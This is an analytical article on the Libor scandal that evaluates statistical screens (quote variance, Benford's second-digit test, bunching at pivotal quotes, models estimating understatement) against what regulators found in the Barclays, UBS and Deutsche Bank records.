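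The Fed's target, which was still 5.25 per cent on 7 August 2007 according to CNNMoney's *Read the Fed's statement* (2007), also explains why Libor stayed flat. Abrantes-Metz and Metz note that the overnight federal funds rate and the one-month Treasury bill yield varied more than Libor that year. But a one-month rate depends on what lenders expect overnight rates to average over the month. If the overnight rate jumps by 6 basis points for one day, the 30-day average rises by only 0.2 basis points. Treasury bills are also a poor control because, as Gyntelberg and Wooldridge describe, large changes in their supply periodically disrupted their normal relation to other rates, which helped Libor replace them as the market's benchmark.

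Different banks may have had an innocent reason for quoting the same rate on the same day, because their credit default swap (CDS) spreads, the price of insurance against default, were also close together in the same months. In a chart that Abrantes-Metz showed to the European Commission, the panel banks' five-year spreads are similar and low in early 2007 and separate only with the crisis. Differences in the risk of default within one month would have been even smaller, and rounding could have hidden them. If honest borrowing costs ran from 5.326 to 5.334 per cent and every bank rounded to the nearest basis point, all 16 would quote 5.33 per cent.

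Other Libor panels offer a further check on this explanation. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge found that in the first seven months of 2007, the highest and lowest quotes were 1 to 2 basis points apart in the dollar panel, 2 to 3 in the euro panel, and further apart in the yen panel, whose banks differed more in credit quality. So the quotes varied more where the banks' risks varied more, as one would expect of honest reporting. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge add that quotes usually differ little in calm periods.

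Compressed CDS spreads make close quotes plausible, but they don't show that each bank estimated its own borrowing costs. Some banks may have just submitted the going market rate, which would have been sloppy but hard to distinguish from a truthful quote while all of them could borrow at about that rate. The timing doesn't match exactly either. Michaud and Upper found that the panel banks' CDS spreads began to rise in late July 2007, almost two weeks before the margin between Libor and expected overnight rates did. The delay may have occurred because the CDS contracts covered five years while Libor covered short loans, or because banks were slow to change their quotes.

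A bigger problem for the collusion theory is that Libor closely matched the Fed's Eurodollar rate until August 2007, so the supposed cartel seems to have achieved nothing. A group of banks could have coordinated small moves on particular days, but a year of near-unanimous quotes is poor evidence that they did. The near-unanimity also made cheating by a single bank almost useless. On 8 August 2006, for example, two of the 14 banks that quoted 5.370 could have quoted as low as they liked without changing the average.

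Identical figures had misled investigators before. In the 1970s the US Department of Justice set up a unit to investigate government auctions in which firms submitted identical bids. According to Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, the unit found no conspiracies in six years.

The clustering is more suspicious after August 2007. The banks' CDS spreads had diverged widely by then, so honest quotes should have diverged too, but the middle half of the panel stayed within about 2 basis points. A screen for low variance alone wrongly flags the calm months more strongly than the crisis. Dividing the dispersion of quotes by the dispersion of CDS spreads would have made the screen more useful.

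### The second-digit test

The other well-known pattern test looked at the digits of the published rate. In many collections of numbers, such as the populations of cities, low leading digits are more common than high ones. This regularity is called Benford's law, and auditors and researchers use departures from it to look for invented data. Abrantes-Metz, Villas-Boas and Judge (2011), in *Tracking the Libor rate*, applied the version for second digits to one-month dollar Libor from 2005 to 2008. The law gives the probability that the second digit is d as:

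P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/(10 + d)) + log₁₀(1 + 1/(20 + d)) + … + log₁₀(1 + 1/(90 + d))

Each term is the expected share of numbers that begin with a given pair of digits. For d = 3 the pairs are 13, 23 and so on up to 93, and their shares add up to 10.4 per cent. The probability falls slowly as d increases, from 12.0 per cent for 0 to 8.5 per cent for 9.

The economists took the daily rates in overlapping windows of about six months and compared the share of each digit with Benford's prediction. They summarised the differences with a chi-square statistic, which is zero for a perfect match. With ten possible digits, a value above 21.97 should arise by chance only 1 per cent of the time. The statistic climbed steeply from early 2006, reaching 858.5 in six consecutive windows spanning September 2006 to July 2007. The economists called their analysis exploratory, but said biased quotes, manipulation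 or collusion were a likely explanation.

The score of 858.5 arose because the second digit was a 3 on every day in those six windows. One-month Libor was about 5.32 per cent, and the second digit is 3 for any rate from 5.30 to 5.39. The Fed's target was fixed at 5.25, so honest banks had no reason to quote rates outside that range.

Benford's law applies to numbers spread over a wide range, ideally several powers of ten. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues recognised that interest rates change too little for their first digits to follow it, but expected the second digit to vary enough. Over nearly two decades it does, and they could not reject the law for either Libor or the federal funds rate from 1987 to 2005. But over six months the second digit can stay the same, just as the first does.

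The Fed's target is a good control because the panel banks did not set it. From September 2006 to July 2007, its second digit was always a 2. The same formula gives the target a score of about 819, almost as bad as Libor's. The Economist nevertheless reported in December 2012 that Libor had been much more likely than another benchmark rate to depart from Benford patterns (the passage is reproduced on NYU Stern's *Prof. Rosa Abrantes-Metz's research on the LIBOR scandal*, 2012).

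The paper gives 2005 a score of 15.86, which is below the cutoff and makes the year look normal. But that value comes from using percentages in the formula, as though the year had 100 business days instead of about 260. With the actual number of days, the score is about 41, so even 2005 is well above the cutoff. The cutoff is also valid only if each day's digit is independent of the last. Libor is usually very close to its value the day before, so the test exaggerates how surprising a run of identical digits is.

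The scores rose again in 2008, to 380 for May to October, when 68 per cent of the second digits were 4. The Fed held its target at 2 per cent for most of that time, and one-month Libor settled a little below 2.5. Some banks may well have been lowballing in those months, but the digits would have bunched the same way even if none had been.

For December 2007 to April 2008, by contrast, the paper gives a score of 14.8, which it counts as a return to normal. Yet bids at the Fed and inferred loans suggest that quotes were too low in the weeks after Bear Stearns failed, which fall within this window. The Fed was cutting its target quickly in those months, so Libor passed through many second digits. Subtracting 20 basis points from every rate would have changed the digits without making them less varied.

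## Tests built on how the average was computed, 2010–2023

Two years before the Barclays fine, Snider and Youle (2010) proposed a test in *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?* that, unlike the variance and digit tests, started from what a bank stood to gain from a false quote. They worked out what a bank with contracts tied to Libor would quote if it knew the rules for computing the average, and looked for such quotes in the data. Youle's dissertation contains a later version of the test.

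### Where a shaded quote should land

In the model, a bank weighs the gain from moving the published rate against the cost of straying from the truth:

payoff = v × L − (δ ÷ 2) × (q − c)²

L is the published rate, q is the bank's quote and c is its true borrowing cost. The bank's exposure, v, is what it gains when the published rate rises by one unit, so v is negative for a bank that profits from a lower rate. The penalty, δ, reflects the risk that regulators or other banks will notice a false quote. Because the formula squares the misstatement, misstating a quote by 2 basis points carries four times the penalty of misstating it by 1.

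The bank should keep shading until one more step would cost as much as it earns. While the quote counts towards the average, a small change in it moves the average by an eighth as much, and so earns an eighth of v. If the quote doesn't count, the change earns nothing. Balancing the expected gain against the rising penalty gives a rule:

quote = true cost + v ÷ (8δ) × chance that the quote counts

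In the invented panel of 16 quotes from 5.26 to 5.41 per cent, the bank with a true cost of 5.36 wants a lower rate and, for now, knows what the other 15 will quote. Its lower pivotal quote is 5.29, as before.

| Strength of the incentive, v ÷ (8δ) | Quote if it always counted | Quote the bank chooses |
|---|---|---|
| −2 basis points | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| −4 basis points | 5.32 | 5.32 |
| −7 basis points | 5.29 | 5.29 |
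| −10 basis points | 5.26 | 5.29 |
| −20 basis points | 5.16 | 5.29 |

A bank with more at stake lowers its quote further, but only to 5.29. Another bank with a true borrowing cost of 5.33 and a strong enough incentive would also stop at 5.29, so quotes pile up there. Quotes from banks that want a higher rate pile up at the upper edge.

Real banks have to guess where the edge will be, so their quotes pile up less sharply there. Suppose the bank with an incentive of −10 thinks that a quote of 5.31 has an even chance of counting toward the average. The rule then gives 5.36 minus half of 10 basis points, so the bank submits 5.31.

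### A benchmark made from the quotes

Honest quotes can also fall near the fourth-lowest, since some bank must be fourth-lowest and in a calm market most of the others will be close to it. The test therefore requires an estimate of how many honest quotes would land there. Nobody outside the banks knew their true borrowing costs, so Youle built a benchmark from the quotes themselves, with a statistical model that predicts each bank's quote from the whole panel's recent quotes.

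The model allows for similar banks moving together, as two American banks might, but not for a bank following whichever bank is fourth-lowest that day. Suppose JPMorgan is usually fourth-lowest and Citigroup is usually next to it. If the two stay close wherever they rank, the model will predict that closeness. If JPMorgan moves away and Citigroup's quotes stay close to those of the new fourth-lowest bank instead, the model won't predict it, and the excess closeness counts as evidence of shading. The test works only if the banks change places often enough, which they did. A bank's daily rank typically differed from its own average by about four places.

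The benchmark comes from quotes that may themselves be false, so it can hide some of the manipulation. If Citigroup shaded its quote to the lower edge on most days, the model would treat that as Citigroup's normal cost, and its predicted quotes would bunch near the edge too.

What contamination should not reproduce is a sharp edge. A manipulating bank stops at the pivotal quote, while predictions scatter smoothly on both sides of it. Youle therefore looked for a shortage of quotes just below the lower pivotal quote and a surplus at or just above it. For three-month dollar Libor, he found these shares in the band within one basis point below:

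| Period | Actual quotes | Quotes predicted by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to July 2007 | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| August 2007 to August 2008 | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| September 2008 to January 2009 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| February to September 2009 | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| October 2009 to January 2011 | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Whole sample | 7.1% | 10.5% |

Many of the quotes missing from the band were instead at or just above the pivotal quote, as the theory predicts. The shortage was statistically significant in every period but the last, and a half-point band showed a shortage in the last period too. In that period, 62 per cent of quotes repeated the previous day's figure, which makes actual and predicted quotes hard to tell apart.

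Youle found a similar pattern at the upper edge. Different banks seemed to push in opposite directions at the same time, and the groups kept changing, so he saw little sign of one lasting cartel. Bunching also weakened after Lehman's collapse, when banks had the strongest reason to submit low rates. That fits the idea that the test detects manipulation driven by trading motives rather than by worries about reputation.

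### Honest ties can look like shading

The shortage was largest before the crisis, but the test is also most likely to mislead in that period. On 2 January 2007, 15 of the 16 banks quoted 5.36 per cent and the other quoted 5.355. For each of the 15, the fourth-lowest of the other quotes was also 5.36, so all 15 were exactly at the pivotal quote. But none of them could have lowered the average by quoting a lower rate, as was also the case on 8 August 2006.

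The way the test sorts ties makes this worse. A quote equal to the lower pivotal quote goes into the band above it, and a quote equal to the upper pivotal quote goes into the band below it. If 16 honest banks all quoted the same rate, they would all look bunched at both edges.

Predicted quotes are less likely to tie than actual ones. Suppose one bank's true borrowing cost is 5.358% and the pivotal bank's is 5.360%. If both banks round to the nearest basis point, they tie at 5.36%. An unrounded prediction puts the first bank 0.2 basis points lower, in the band where honest quotes should fall under the test, so rounding alone produces a shortage of quotes below the edge and a surplus on it.

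Youle tried bands of different widths partly because of rounding, but a wider band doesn't solve this problem, since the tie is at the boundary. Rounding the predictions the same way as the quotes would have helped, but the dissertation doesn't mention doing that. The problem is serious mainly when true costs are closer together than the rounding unit. If they are several basis points apart, rounding moves about as many quotes into the band as out of it.

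On a quarter of the days in the early part of the sample, the two edges of the middle group were no more than half a basis point apart. From August 2007 to August 2008, they were 17 basis points apart on average. The smaller shortage during the crisis is therefore better evidence of shading than the larger one before it. Repeating the test only on days when the edges were well apart would show how much of the early result still holds.

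Banks may also round their quotes more when markets are under stress. *Cheap Talk and Strategic Rounding in Libor Submissions* (2019) models quotes as messages to possible lenders. In calm markets, a bank does best by quoting its exact borrowing cost, since a false quote attracts either too few offers or offers that are too expensive. When lenders worry about default, every bank is tempted to understate its cost a little, so lenders stop believing precise numbers. A rounded quote is more credible because the bank would have to move to the next round number to mislead anyone.

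The paper finds that banks did round more as the price of insurance against their default rose, but that this happened just when Youle's bunching faded. Strategic rounding therefore can't explain the large shortage before the crisis, though ordinary rounding of nearly equal costs might. The theory also doesn't imply that quotes matched banks' actual borrowing costs. If every bank quoted 20 basis points below its cost and lenders knew it, lenders could still learn what they needed from the quotes.

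### How far to trust a flag on one bank

Youle's simulations leave some doubt about how well the test works on individual banks. The text of the dissertation gives the high detection rates already described, 97 to 100 per cent for frequent, strong manipulation. The table printed with it shows much lower ones. Each cell below gives the share of samples in which the test flagged a manipulating bank, followed by the share in which it flagged an honest one:

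| Strongest incentive in the simulation | 150 days | 250 days | 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 basis points | 40% / 16% | 45% / 10% | 60% / 11% |
| 4.2 basis points | 42% / 21% | 46% / 22% | 60% / 29% |
| 2.5 basis points | 29% / 20% | 34% / 17% | 42% / 23% |

The text describes runs that also varied the frequency of manipulation, but the table doesn't include that variation, so the two probably come from different versions of the simulation. The table is safer to rely on because it also reports the false alarms. Youle set the test to flag 5 per cent of honest banks, but it flagged 10 to 29 per cent of them.

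With 500 days of data and the middle level of incentive, the test flagged 60 per cent of manipulators and 29 per cent of honest banks. If a bank had a 50 per cent chance of manipulating before the test, a flag would raise that chance to only about 67 per cent. With the strongest incentive, a flag would raise it to about 85 per cent.

Even these figures may be too favourable. Every simulated panel had 12 potential manipulators, so the table doesn't show how often the test would flag a bank on an honest panel. The simulated costs were also unrounded, which rules out the ties that cause problems in the real data.

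The test's chance of detecting manipulation also depends on how often banks cheated. In one illustrative case, a potential manipulator would have a reason to shade its quote on about a sixth of days. *Cheap Talk and Strategic Rounding in Libor Submissions* points out that investigators counted 173 requests to Barclays' dollar submitters, equal to only 1 per cent of the bank's quotes across all 15 loan lengths from January 2005 to May 2009. Most requests concerned one-month and three-month rates, and if all of them did, they would cover about 7.5 per cent of the quotes for those two lengths. On either figure, manipulation may have been rarer than in the simulation, and the test would then have been less likely to detect it.

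### Bunched quotes and an unchanged average

Even where bunching is real, it doesn't show that Libor was wrong. Suppose two banks in the invented panel, with true costs of 5.31 and 5.32, want a lower rate, and two others, with true costs of 5.35 and 5.36, want a higher one. The first pair quote 5.29 and the second pair 5.38. There are now three quotes at each of those numbers, including the honest ones:

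| | Eight quotes that count | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.30, 5.31, 5.32, 5.33, 5.34, 5.35, 5.36, 5.37 | 5.335 |
| Two banks shade down | 5.29, 5.29, 5.30, 5.33, 5.34, 5.35, 5.36, 5.37 | 5.32875 |
| Two shade down and two shade up | 5.29, 5.29, 5.30, 5.33, 5.34, 5.37, 5.38, 5.38 | 5.335 |

When only the first pair cheat, the average falls by 0.625 basis points. When both pairs cheat, the average doesn't move, although a quarter of the panel has submitted false quotes. The bunching test can detect the false quotes, but measuring the damage requires an estimate of what the banks would have quoted honestly.

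### Estimating the honest rate from influence

Youle made such an estimate for October 2005 to October 2009, and later researchers tried other approaches. They all had to assume something about true borrowing costs that they couldn't check directly:

| Model | Main data | Assumption that stands in for the true cost | Estimated understatement of Libor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youle | Quotes, market rates, prices of default insurance | The previous day's spread of quotes is unrelated to a bank's private cost today | Little before the crisis; nearly 8 basis points by late 2009, from trading motives alone |
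| Bonaldi | Quotes only | All banks have the same average cost, and each bank's mean cost equals its median | At least 22 basis points on average in late 2008 |
| King and Lewis | Quotes, prices of default insurance | At each loan length, all banks pay the same premium for scarce cash | About 5 basis points on average from 2007 to 2013; 25 to 30 in early 2009 |

Youle's method relies on day-to-day changes in a bank's influence over the average. He recomputed each day's Libor as if one bank had quoted a quarter of a basis point more. The average either rose by an eighth of that or didn't move. A bank couldn't know in advance which would happen, so he estimated its expected influence by averaging the results over days with similar conditions.

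He then looked at whether a bank's quotes tended to be higher or lower when it had more influence on the average. Suppose a bank's quote is close to what market rates and its default risk would predict when the quote is unlikely to count toward the average, but 5 basis points lower when it probably will count. That bank probably gains from a lower rate.

But an honest bank can show the same pattern. If its costs are usually near the top of the panel, its quote will count mainly on days when its costs fall. To separate manipulation from honest quoting, Youle needed something that changes a bank's influence without changing its private cost. He used the previous day's gap between the edges of the middle group. A wide gap one day usually means a wide gap the next, which gives a bank more room to move the average.

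This assumption is easiest to accept in a calm market. In a crisis the gap widens because lenders treat banks differently, and the same stress may change a bank's borrowing cost in ways that Youle's market rates and insurance prices don't reflect. An unmeasured change in cost could then appear in the model's estimates as a response to influence.

Youle had enough data to estimate incentives for banks in 11 of the panel's 16 places. Seven seemed to want a lower Libor and four, including UBS and Credit Suisse, a higher one. The largest estimate was for Barclays, the first bank to admit manipulation, with quotes shaded down by 13.5 basis points on average. But the standard error was 24.5, so the estimate is almost useless as evidence about Barclays. Taken literally, it implies that Barclays shaded its quote by 66 basis points when it was certain the quote would count, which is hard to believe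 because the edges of the range that counted were usually much closer together than that.

Youle found that Libor was largely accurate for the panel as a whole before the crisis, when near-identical quotes left each bank little influence over the rate. The estimated distortion grew as the quotes spread out, and by the end of October 2009 Libor was nearly 8 basis points too low. He calculated that a distortion of this size would have cost American municipalities $455 million over the period on the roughly $500 billion of interest rate swaps they held.

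The estimate of 8 basis points is not very secure. When Youle used the same incentives to simulate the panel in the third quarter of 2009, Libor came out only 3.0 basis points too low, and replacing the trimmed mean with the median eliminated that gap. Neither figure includes lowballing, because the model absorbs any shift in a bank's quotes caused by concern for its reputation into a separate constant for each quarter. Youle's "manipulation-free" Libor estimates what banks would have quoted without trading motives, which may still be well below what they actually paid.

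### Estimating it from the quotes alone

Bonaldi added lowballing to the model and used no outside prices in his main estimate. Slightly simplified, his rule is:

quote = true cost + trading incentive × chance that the quote counts − lowballing

Lowballing lowers all of a bank's quotes by the same amount, whatever its borrowing cost that day. A trading motive has the most effect when a quote is likely to count toward the average, so it shifts quotes near the middle of the panel more than those at the extremes, which makes the distribution of the bank's quotes lopsided.

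For each day, Bonaldi first subtracted the panel's average quote from each bank's quote, which removes changes in interest rates that affect every bank. He assumed that a bank's remaining borrowing costs are as likely to be above their mean as below it, so he attributed any difference between the mean and median of its relative quotes to trading. He also assumed that all banks have the same average cost over several months, so if one bank still quoted lower than the others after he allowed for trading, he attributed that difference to lowballing.

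Under these assumptions, Bonaldi's method can measure only how much more some banks lowballed than others, not how far the whole panel did. Suppose three banks quote 2.90, 2.80 and 2.70 per cent on average, and none has a trading motive. The method takes the highest quote as honest, so it estimates that the other two are 10 and 20 basis points too low, and that the average is 10 too low. If all three had lowballed by another 20, the differences between them would be the same and the estimate would still be 10. He therefore describes the result as a lower bound.

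It is a lower bound only if the banks really had the same average cost. If the bank quoting 2.70 could borrow 20 basis points more cheaply than the first, and the bank quoting 2.80 could borrow 10 more cheaply, all three would be honest and the estimate would still be 10. Bonaldi's results for three-month dollar Libor were:

| Period | Average understatement, at least |
|---|---|
| September 2005 to early September 2007 | 0.6 basis points |
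| September 2007 to mid-September 2008 | about 2 basis points |
| Mid-September to December 2008 | 22 basis points |
| February to December 2009 | 7 basis points |
| 2010 | 8 basis points |

The abstract rounds the figure for the months after Lehman's failure up to 25 basis points. The gap reached 30 basis points on 24 September 2008. Bonaldi considered the evidence of any distortion before September 2007 very weak.

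He then compared the estimates with outside rates he had not used to produce them. From June 2008, his estimated honest rate was between the New York Funding Rate, which came from ICAP's anonymous survey, and the Fed's Eurodollar rate on 85 per cent of days. This supports the rough size of the estimate, but the test was fairly easy to pass after Lehman's collapse because the two outside rates were so far apart.

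The results for individual banks are much less convincing. After Lehman failed, JPMorgan had the largest lowballing estimate, 47 basis points, but it was also below the middle group more often than any other bank in Youle's sample. If JPMorgan could borrow more cheaply than other banks, the model would count that advantage as lowballing. Barclays, which was often near the top of the panel, had an estimate of zero, yet the FSA found that it did lowball in those months. Because the estimate is a lower bound, it doesn't contradict the FSA's finding, but the model didn't detect the lowballing.

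Bonaldi's finding of almost no distortion before September 2007 also depends on his method, which measures lowballing by the differences between banks' average quotes. In those years the banks quoted nearly the same rate, so the method would have detected almost nothing even if every quote had been 20 basis points too low. Libor's close match with the Fed's Eurodollar rate is stronger evidence that Libor was about right.

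This does not rule out the trading that Youle's bunching test was designed to find. Bonaldi assumed each bank's incentives stayed constant for months at a time, up to a year, and Youle estimated a long-run average exposure, so both models could miss traders whose preferred rate changed from week to week. False quotes before the crisis are compatible with an accurate average, but they could still have cost the other side of a contract money on particular days.

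### The same shortfall with two explanations

Youle and Bonaldi estimated that Libor was too low by similar amounts in 2009, but they attributed the gap to different motives. Youle estimated nearly 8 basis points, all from trading motives. Bonaldi estimated an average of 7 basis points for February to December, mostly from lowballing, with trading usually accounting for only about 1 basis point at each bank. If both motives had lowered Libor as much as the two models suggest, it should have been roughly 15 basis points too low.

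When Bonaldi set lowballing to zero and estimated his model again, he found distortions between 8 basis points down and 4 up, close to the results of earlier work that considered only trading. If trading is the only motive in the model, some of the pattern in the quotes that might come from lowballing can be counted as trading. Youle's estimate is therefore hard to read as a measure of trading alone, although his quarterly constants should absorb any lowballing that stays steady for three months.

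Bonaldi's explanation depends just as much on assuming equal average costs. To check it, he let average costs differ between banks and used an outside rate as the measure of costs common to them all. These are the average sizes of misreporting that he found, in basis points:

| Period | Outside rate | Lowballing | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September to December 2008 | Eurodollar rate | 92.7 | 6.7 |
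| Mid-September to December 2008 | New York Funding Rate | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| February to December 2009 | Eurodollar rate | 29.4 | 2.4 |
| February to December 2009 | New York Funding Rate | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Lowballing was the larger motive in late 2008 whether the outside rate was the Eurodollar rate or the New York Funding Rate, so that conclusion is fairly solid. The result for 2009 depends on which rate is used. Lowballing was about 12 times as large as trading with the Eurodollar rate, but it almost disappeared with the New York Funding Rate. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* also reports evidence of both motives, but it does not show which mattered more in 2009.

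### Fear of standing out

King and Lewis mainly wanted to separate the premium for default risk from the premium for scarce cash. Because false quotes would have distorted the result, they modelled each quote as the sum of those two premiums and a correction for misreporting.

King and Lewis's correction includes two penalties. The first rises as a bank's quote moves away from its true borrowing cost, as in Youle's model. The second rises as the quote moves away from the average of the other banks' quotes. The evidence for the second penalty is that quotes varied far less than default risk. After August 2007, the standard deviation of the banks' 12-month default insurance prices averaged half of their mean. The standard deviation of the margin between 12-month Libor quotes and a nearly risk-free rate averaged only a tenth of its mean. King and Lewis estimated that the first penalty averaged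 only 4 per cent of the second.

Fear of standing out can make individual quotes badly wrong without changing Libor. If three banks' true costs are 2.60, 2.80 and 3.00 per cent and all of them quote 2.80, two quotes are wrong by 20 basis points but the average is right. King and Lewis's correction to the average therefore comes from a separate incentive to quote low or high. They assumed that this incentive has more effect as banks' insurance prices move further apart, because a false quote is harder to spot when honest quotes would differ widely.

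The correction made a large difference to their main result. Without it, the estimated premium for default risk was close to zero and turned slightly negative at the height of the crisis, as if lenders were charging riskier banks less. Adding the correction more than halved the variation in quotes that the model left unexplained. But the better fit doesn't prove that the banks were lying, because a model that lets each bank's quotes depart from its default risk will also fit better if they depart for other reasons, including differences in banks' need for cash, which King and Lewis assumed away.

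In 2011 the European debt crisis pushed the price of insuring against a bank's default about as high as in 2008 and 2009, and prices varied about as much between banks, but King and Lewis found no significant misreporting. They suggest that banks took more care once regulators were watching. Using their model, they also found that lenders were paying little attention to default risk by then, so banks may have had less to gain from looking safe.

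The models also give different dates for the largest gap between Libor and the banks' true borrowing costs. King and Lewis put it in early 2009, when the price of insuring against the banks' default peaked. Bonaldi put it on 24 September 2008, and his estimate of the average gap for most of 2009 was only 7 basis points. His figure is a minimum, so both estimates could be right. Bids at the Fed's auctions and loans inferred from payment records support the earlier date, and this evidence doesn't depend on either model's assumptions.

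## What the banks' own records showed, and how each screen scores

In June 2012 Barclays became the first bank to settle, and regulators published extracts from its emails, chat messages and recorded calls. Other banks settled later. The records sometimes show what a bank's own staff thought the quote should have been, next to the number they submitted. This makes them a partial check on the screens, though they don't give a bank's true borrowing cost for every day.

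### What Barclays did

The FSA found that at least 14 derivatives traders at Barclays asked for quotes that suited their positions. Besides the 173 requests about dollar Libor, it counted 58 about Euribor, the equivalent rate for euros, and 26 about yen Libor. In February 2006 the dollar traders sent requests on 16 of the 20 days when Barclays submitted quotes. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2012), found that the requests were routine from at least mid-2005 until the autumn of 2007 and continued sporadically into 2009.

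The FSA examined 111 dollar requests from January 2006 to early August 2007 to see whether the submitters had complied. It compared Barclays' quote, and its rank among the panel's quotes, with those of the day before. About 70 per cent of the quotes were consistent with the request, 14 per cent were inconsistent and 16 per cent were unclear. If the requests had made no difference, consistent and inconsistent quotes should have been about equally common, but there were five times as many consistent ones. Some of the matches were probably coincidences, since a trader who saw rates falling might ask for a low quote that Barclays would have submitted anyway.

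The shifts were tiny. On 13 March 2006, when the desk had about $80 billion of contracts due to reset, the submitter told a trader that he would quote 4.90 per cent although he should be posting 4.91. On 18 December 2006, another quarterly settlement date for futures, Barclays lowered its three-month quote by half a basis point for a single day, which a submitter had set himself a calendar reminder to do. The change could have lowered the published rate by at most a sixteenth of a basis point, which would be worth $125,000 on $80 billion of three-month contracts.

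Lowballing was much larger. The regulators' notices record several occasions on which staff at Barclays or UBS compared a dollar quote with what they thought it should be, or with what the bank was paying:

| Date | Bank and loan | Staff's own figure (per cent) | Quote (per cent) | Shortfall (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2007 | Barclays, one month | 5.50 | 5.30 | 20 |
| 4 December 2007 | Barclays, one month | about 5.45 | 5.30 | 15 |
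| 9 April 2008 | UBS, three months | 2.81 (commercial paper) | 2.71 | 10 |
| 16 April 2008 | Barclays, length not stated | about 2.98 | 2.74 | 24 |
| 18 September 2008 | Barclays, one month | 4.75 | 4.50 | 25 |

On 29 November 2007 every bank on the panel raised its one-month quote by 35 to 48 basis points. Barclays had seen an offer in the market at 5.60 per cent, and its submitter meant to quote 5.50. Managers overruled him on a conference call because they expected bad press if Barclays quoted 20 basis points above the next highest bank. Barclays submitted 5.30, the same as the highest quote from the other banks.

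This false quote is among the best documented in the affair, but it had no effect on that day's Libor. Barclays was at the top of the panel whether it quoted 5.50 or 5.30, so the average used the same eight values either way. Between September 2007 and December 2008, its three-month dollar quote was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89 per cent of the time.

Barclays did sometimes move its quotes into the range that counted toward Libor. On 17 March 2008, the day after JPMorgan Chase announced that it would take over Bear Stearns, a manager told a submitter to quote where the rest of the market was quoting. Barclays cut its one-month quote by 23 basis points and its 12-month quote by 46. Market rates may explain part of those cuts, but they don't explain why eight banks now quoted more than Barclays for one month, when only one had on the previous business day.

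### UBS, Deutsche Bank and the use of brokers

In December 2012 the FSA fined UBS £160 million for misconduct between 2005 and 2010. Most of the documented requests concerned yen Libor. UBS traders made more than 800 to their own submitters, more than 80 to traders at four other panel banks, and more than 1,000 to brokers, the intermediaries who arrange deals between banks. UBS also rounded its Swiss franc quotes by a quarter to half a basis point in whichever direction suited its positions. For dollar Libor the FSA found only two such requests, and the submitters do not seem to have acted on either.

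The brokers could influence several banks at once. Some passed UBS's requests directly to other banks' submitters. Others shouted out false offers of cheap loans, or changed the daily Libor estimates they sent to clients, which some banks copied. Some altered the rates on the electronic screens that banks consulted. Anyone who checked a bank's yen quote against broker prices on those days might have been comparing two false numbers.

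In early 2007 a UBS trader wrote that he was keeping three-month yen Libor a basis point too high and would push it a basis point too low in May, when his positions would have reversed. In July 2009 a broker warned him that a sudden drop in UBS's six-month quote would look "fishy", especially if two other banks did the same. He replied that he would stagger the drops. UBS then lowered its quote by one or two basis points every few business days, from 0.72 per cent in late July to 0.60 at the end of August, so a screen for large daily jumps would have missed the decline.

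UBS's attempts to move the published yen rate sometimes succeeded, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 6472-12* on its settlement with the bank.

UBS managers also gave submitters orders to protect the bank's reputation. From August 2007 they told submitters to err on the low side, and after the Wall Street Journal's article in April 2008, to stay in the middle of the pack. In early June 2008 UBS tried moving its dollar quotes towards what it paid on commercial paper, but gave up within about two weeks because no other bank seemed to be doing the same and UBS risked standing out. This is direct evidence of the fear of standing out that King and Lewis had to infer from quotes and insurance prices.

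Deutsche Bank settled in April 2015. According to Financial Planning Today's *FCA and US regulators hit Deutsche with 1.7bn in fines*, its trading desks manipulated quotes in all major currencies from January 2005 to December 2010, and at least 29 people took part. The FCA, the British regulator that replaced the FSA, found that one Deutsche Bank trader agreed with a trader at another panel bank to take his requests into account in yen quotes. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, paid $1.1 billion in penalties. By August 2017, nine banks had paid a total of nearly $9 billion.

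### What started the investigations

The first warnings came from the banks. In June 2005 Credit Suisse told the British Bankers' Association that it suspected some banks of quoting high or low depending on their trading or loan books. Davies reported the association's notes of that meeting for Reuters in 2015, when they came up at the trial of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader whose conviction Britain's Supreme Court later overturned. Risk.net's *BBA and BoE aware of banks submitting false rates* reported another note from 2005, which recorded a consensus among banks that dollar and sterling Libor were 3 to 4 basis points too high. JPMorgan also knew this but did not want the association to correct it.

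The association wrote to the banks asking for accurate rates but did little else with these warnings. Its Libor manager, John Ewan, told the court that he had asked one informant not to name the bank in question, because he had no guidelines on what to do with the name. *BBA avoided knowing which banks were rigging Libor, jury hears* adds that the association could only reprimand a bank or remove it from the panel, and that it never removed one.

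The association also dropped a plan to ask banks for a trade that supported their quotes. In a phone call reported in *Hayes trial hears BBA ditched plan to stop Libor 'low-balling'*, Ewan worried that if a bank's quote then jumped by 20 basis points, journalists would ask whether the bank was in trouble or had been lying before.

Press reports set off the official investigation. The CFTC began to pursue Barclays in the spring of 2008, after media reports had questioned Libor, its chairman told the European Parliament (Gensler 2012, *Remarks of Chairman Gary Gensler*). Gulino reported that Gensler said elsewhere that the trigger was a newspaper article, not a tip from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Journal's articles relied on comparisons with outside prices, so a rough screen did help to start the case.

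But the comparisons pointed to lowballing, and the investigators found the trader requests only after they obtained the banks' messages. In early 2013 the FSA published an internal audit of what it had known between January 2007 and May 2009. The auditors searched 17 million records and found 74 communications that might have suggested lowballing, 26 of which referred to it directly. They found none that suggested traders were manipulating Libor for profit. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, said the authorities in Britain, the United States and elsewhere had discovered trader manipulation only "as a by-product" of their enquiries into lowballing.

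The FSA said its investigation would have taken far longer without Barclays' help, which included access to evidence and witnesses. Barclays had been less open in December 2007, when its compliance department told the FSA that other banks' quotes looked low but did not mention that managers were overruling Barclays' own submitter.

### Inferring a bank's motive from its share price

*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (2019), by the economists Priyank Gandhi, Benjamin Golez, Jens Jackwerth and Alberto Plazzi, added another screen after the settlements. It tests whether banks' quotes followed their financial interests. Banks don't publish their exposure to Libor, so the economists inferred it from share prices. If a bank's shares tend to rise in weeks when Libor rises, after allowing for the stock market and the bank's own risk, the bank probably gains from a higher Libor.

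They estimated this sensitivity over rolling periods of 26 weeks, then checked whether it predicted the bank's average quote in the following month:

next month's quote = λ × exposure + allowances for the bank's risk, the bank itself and the date

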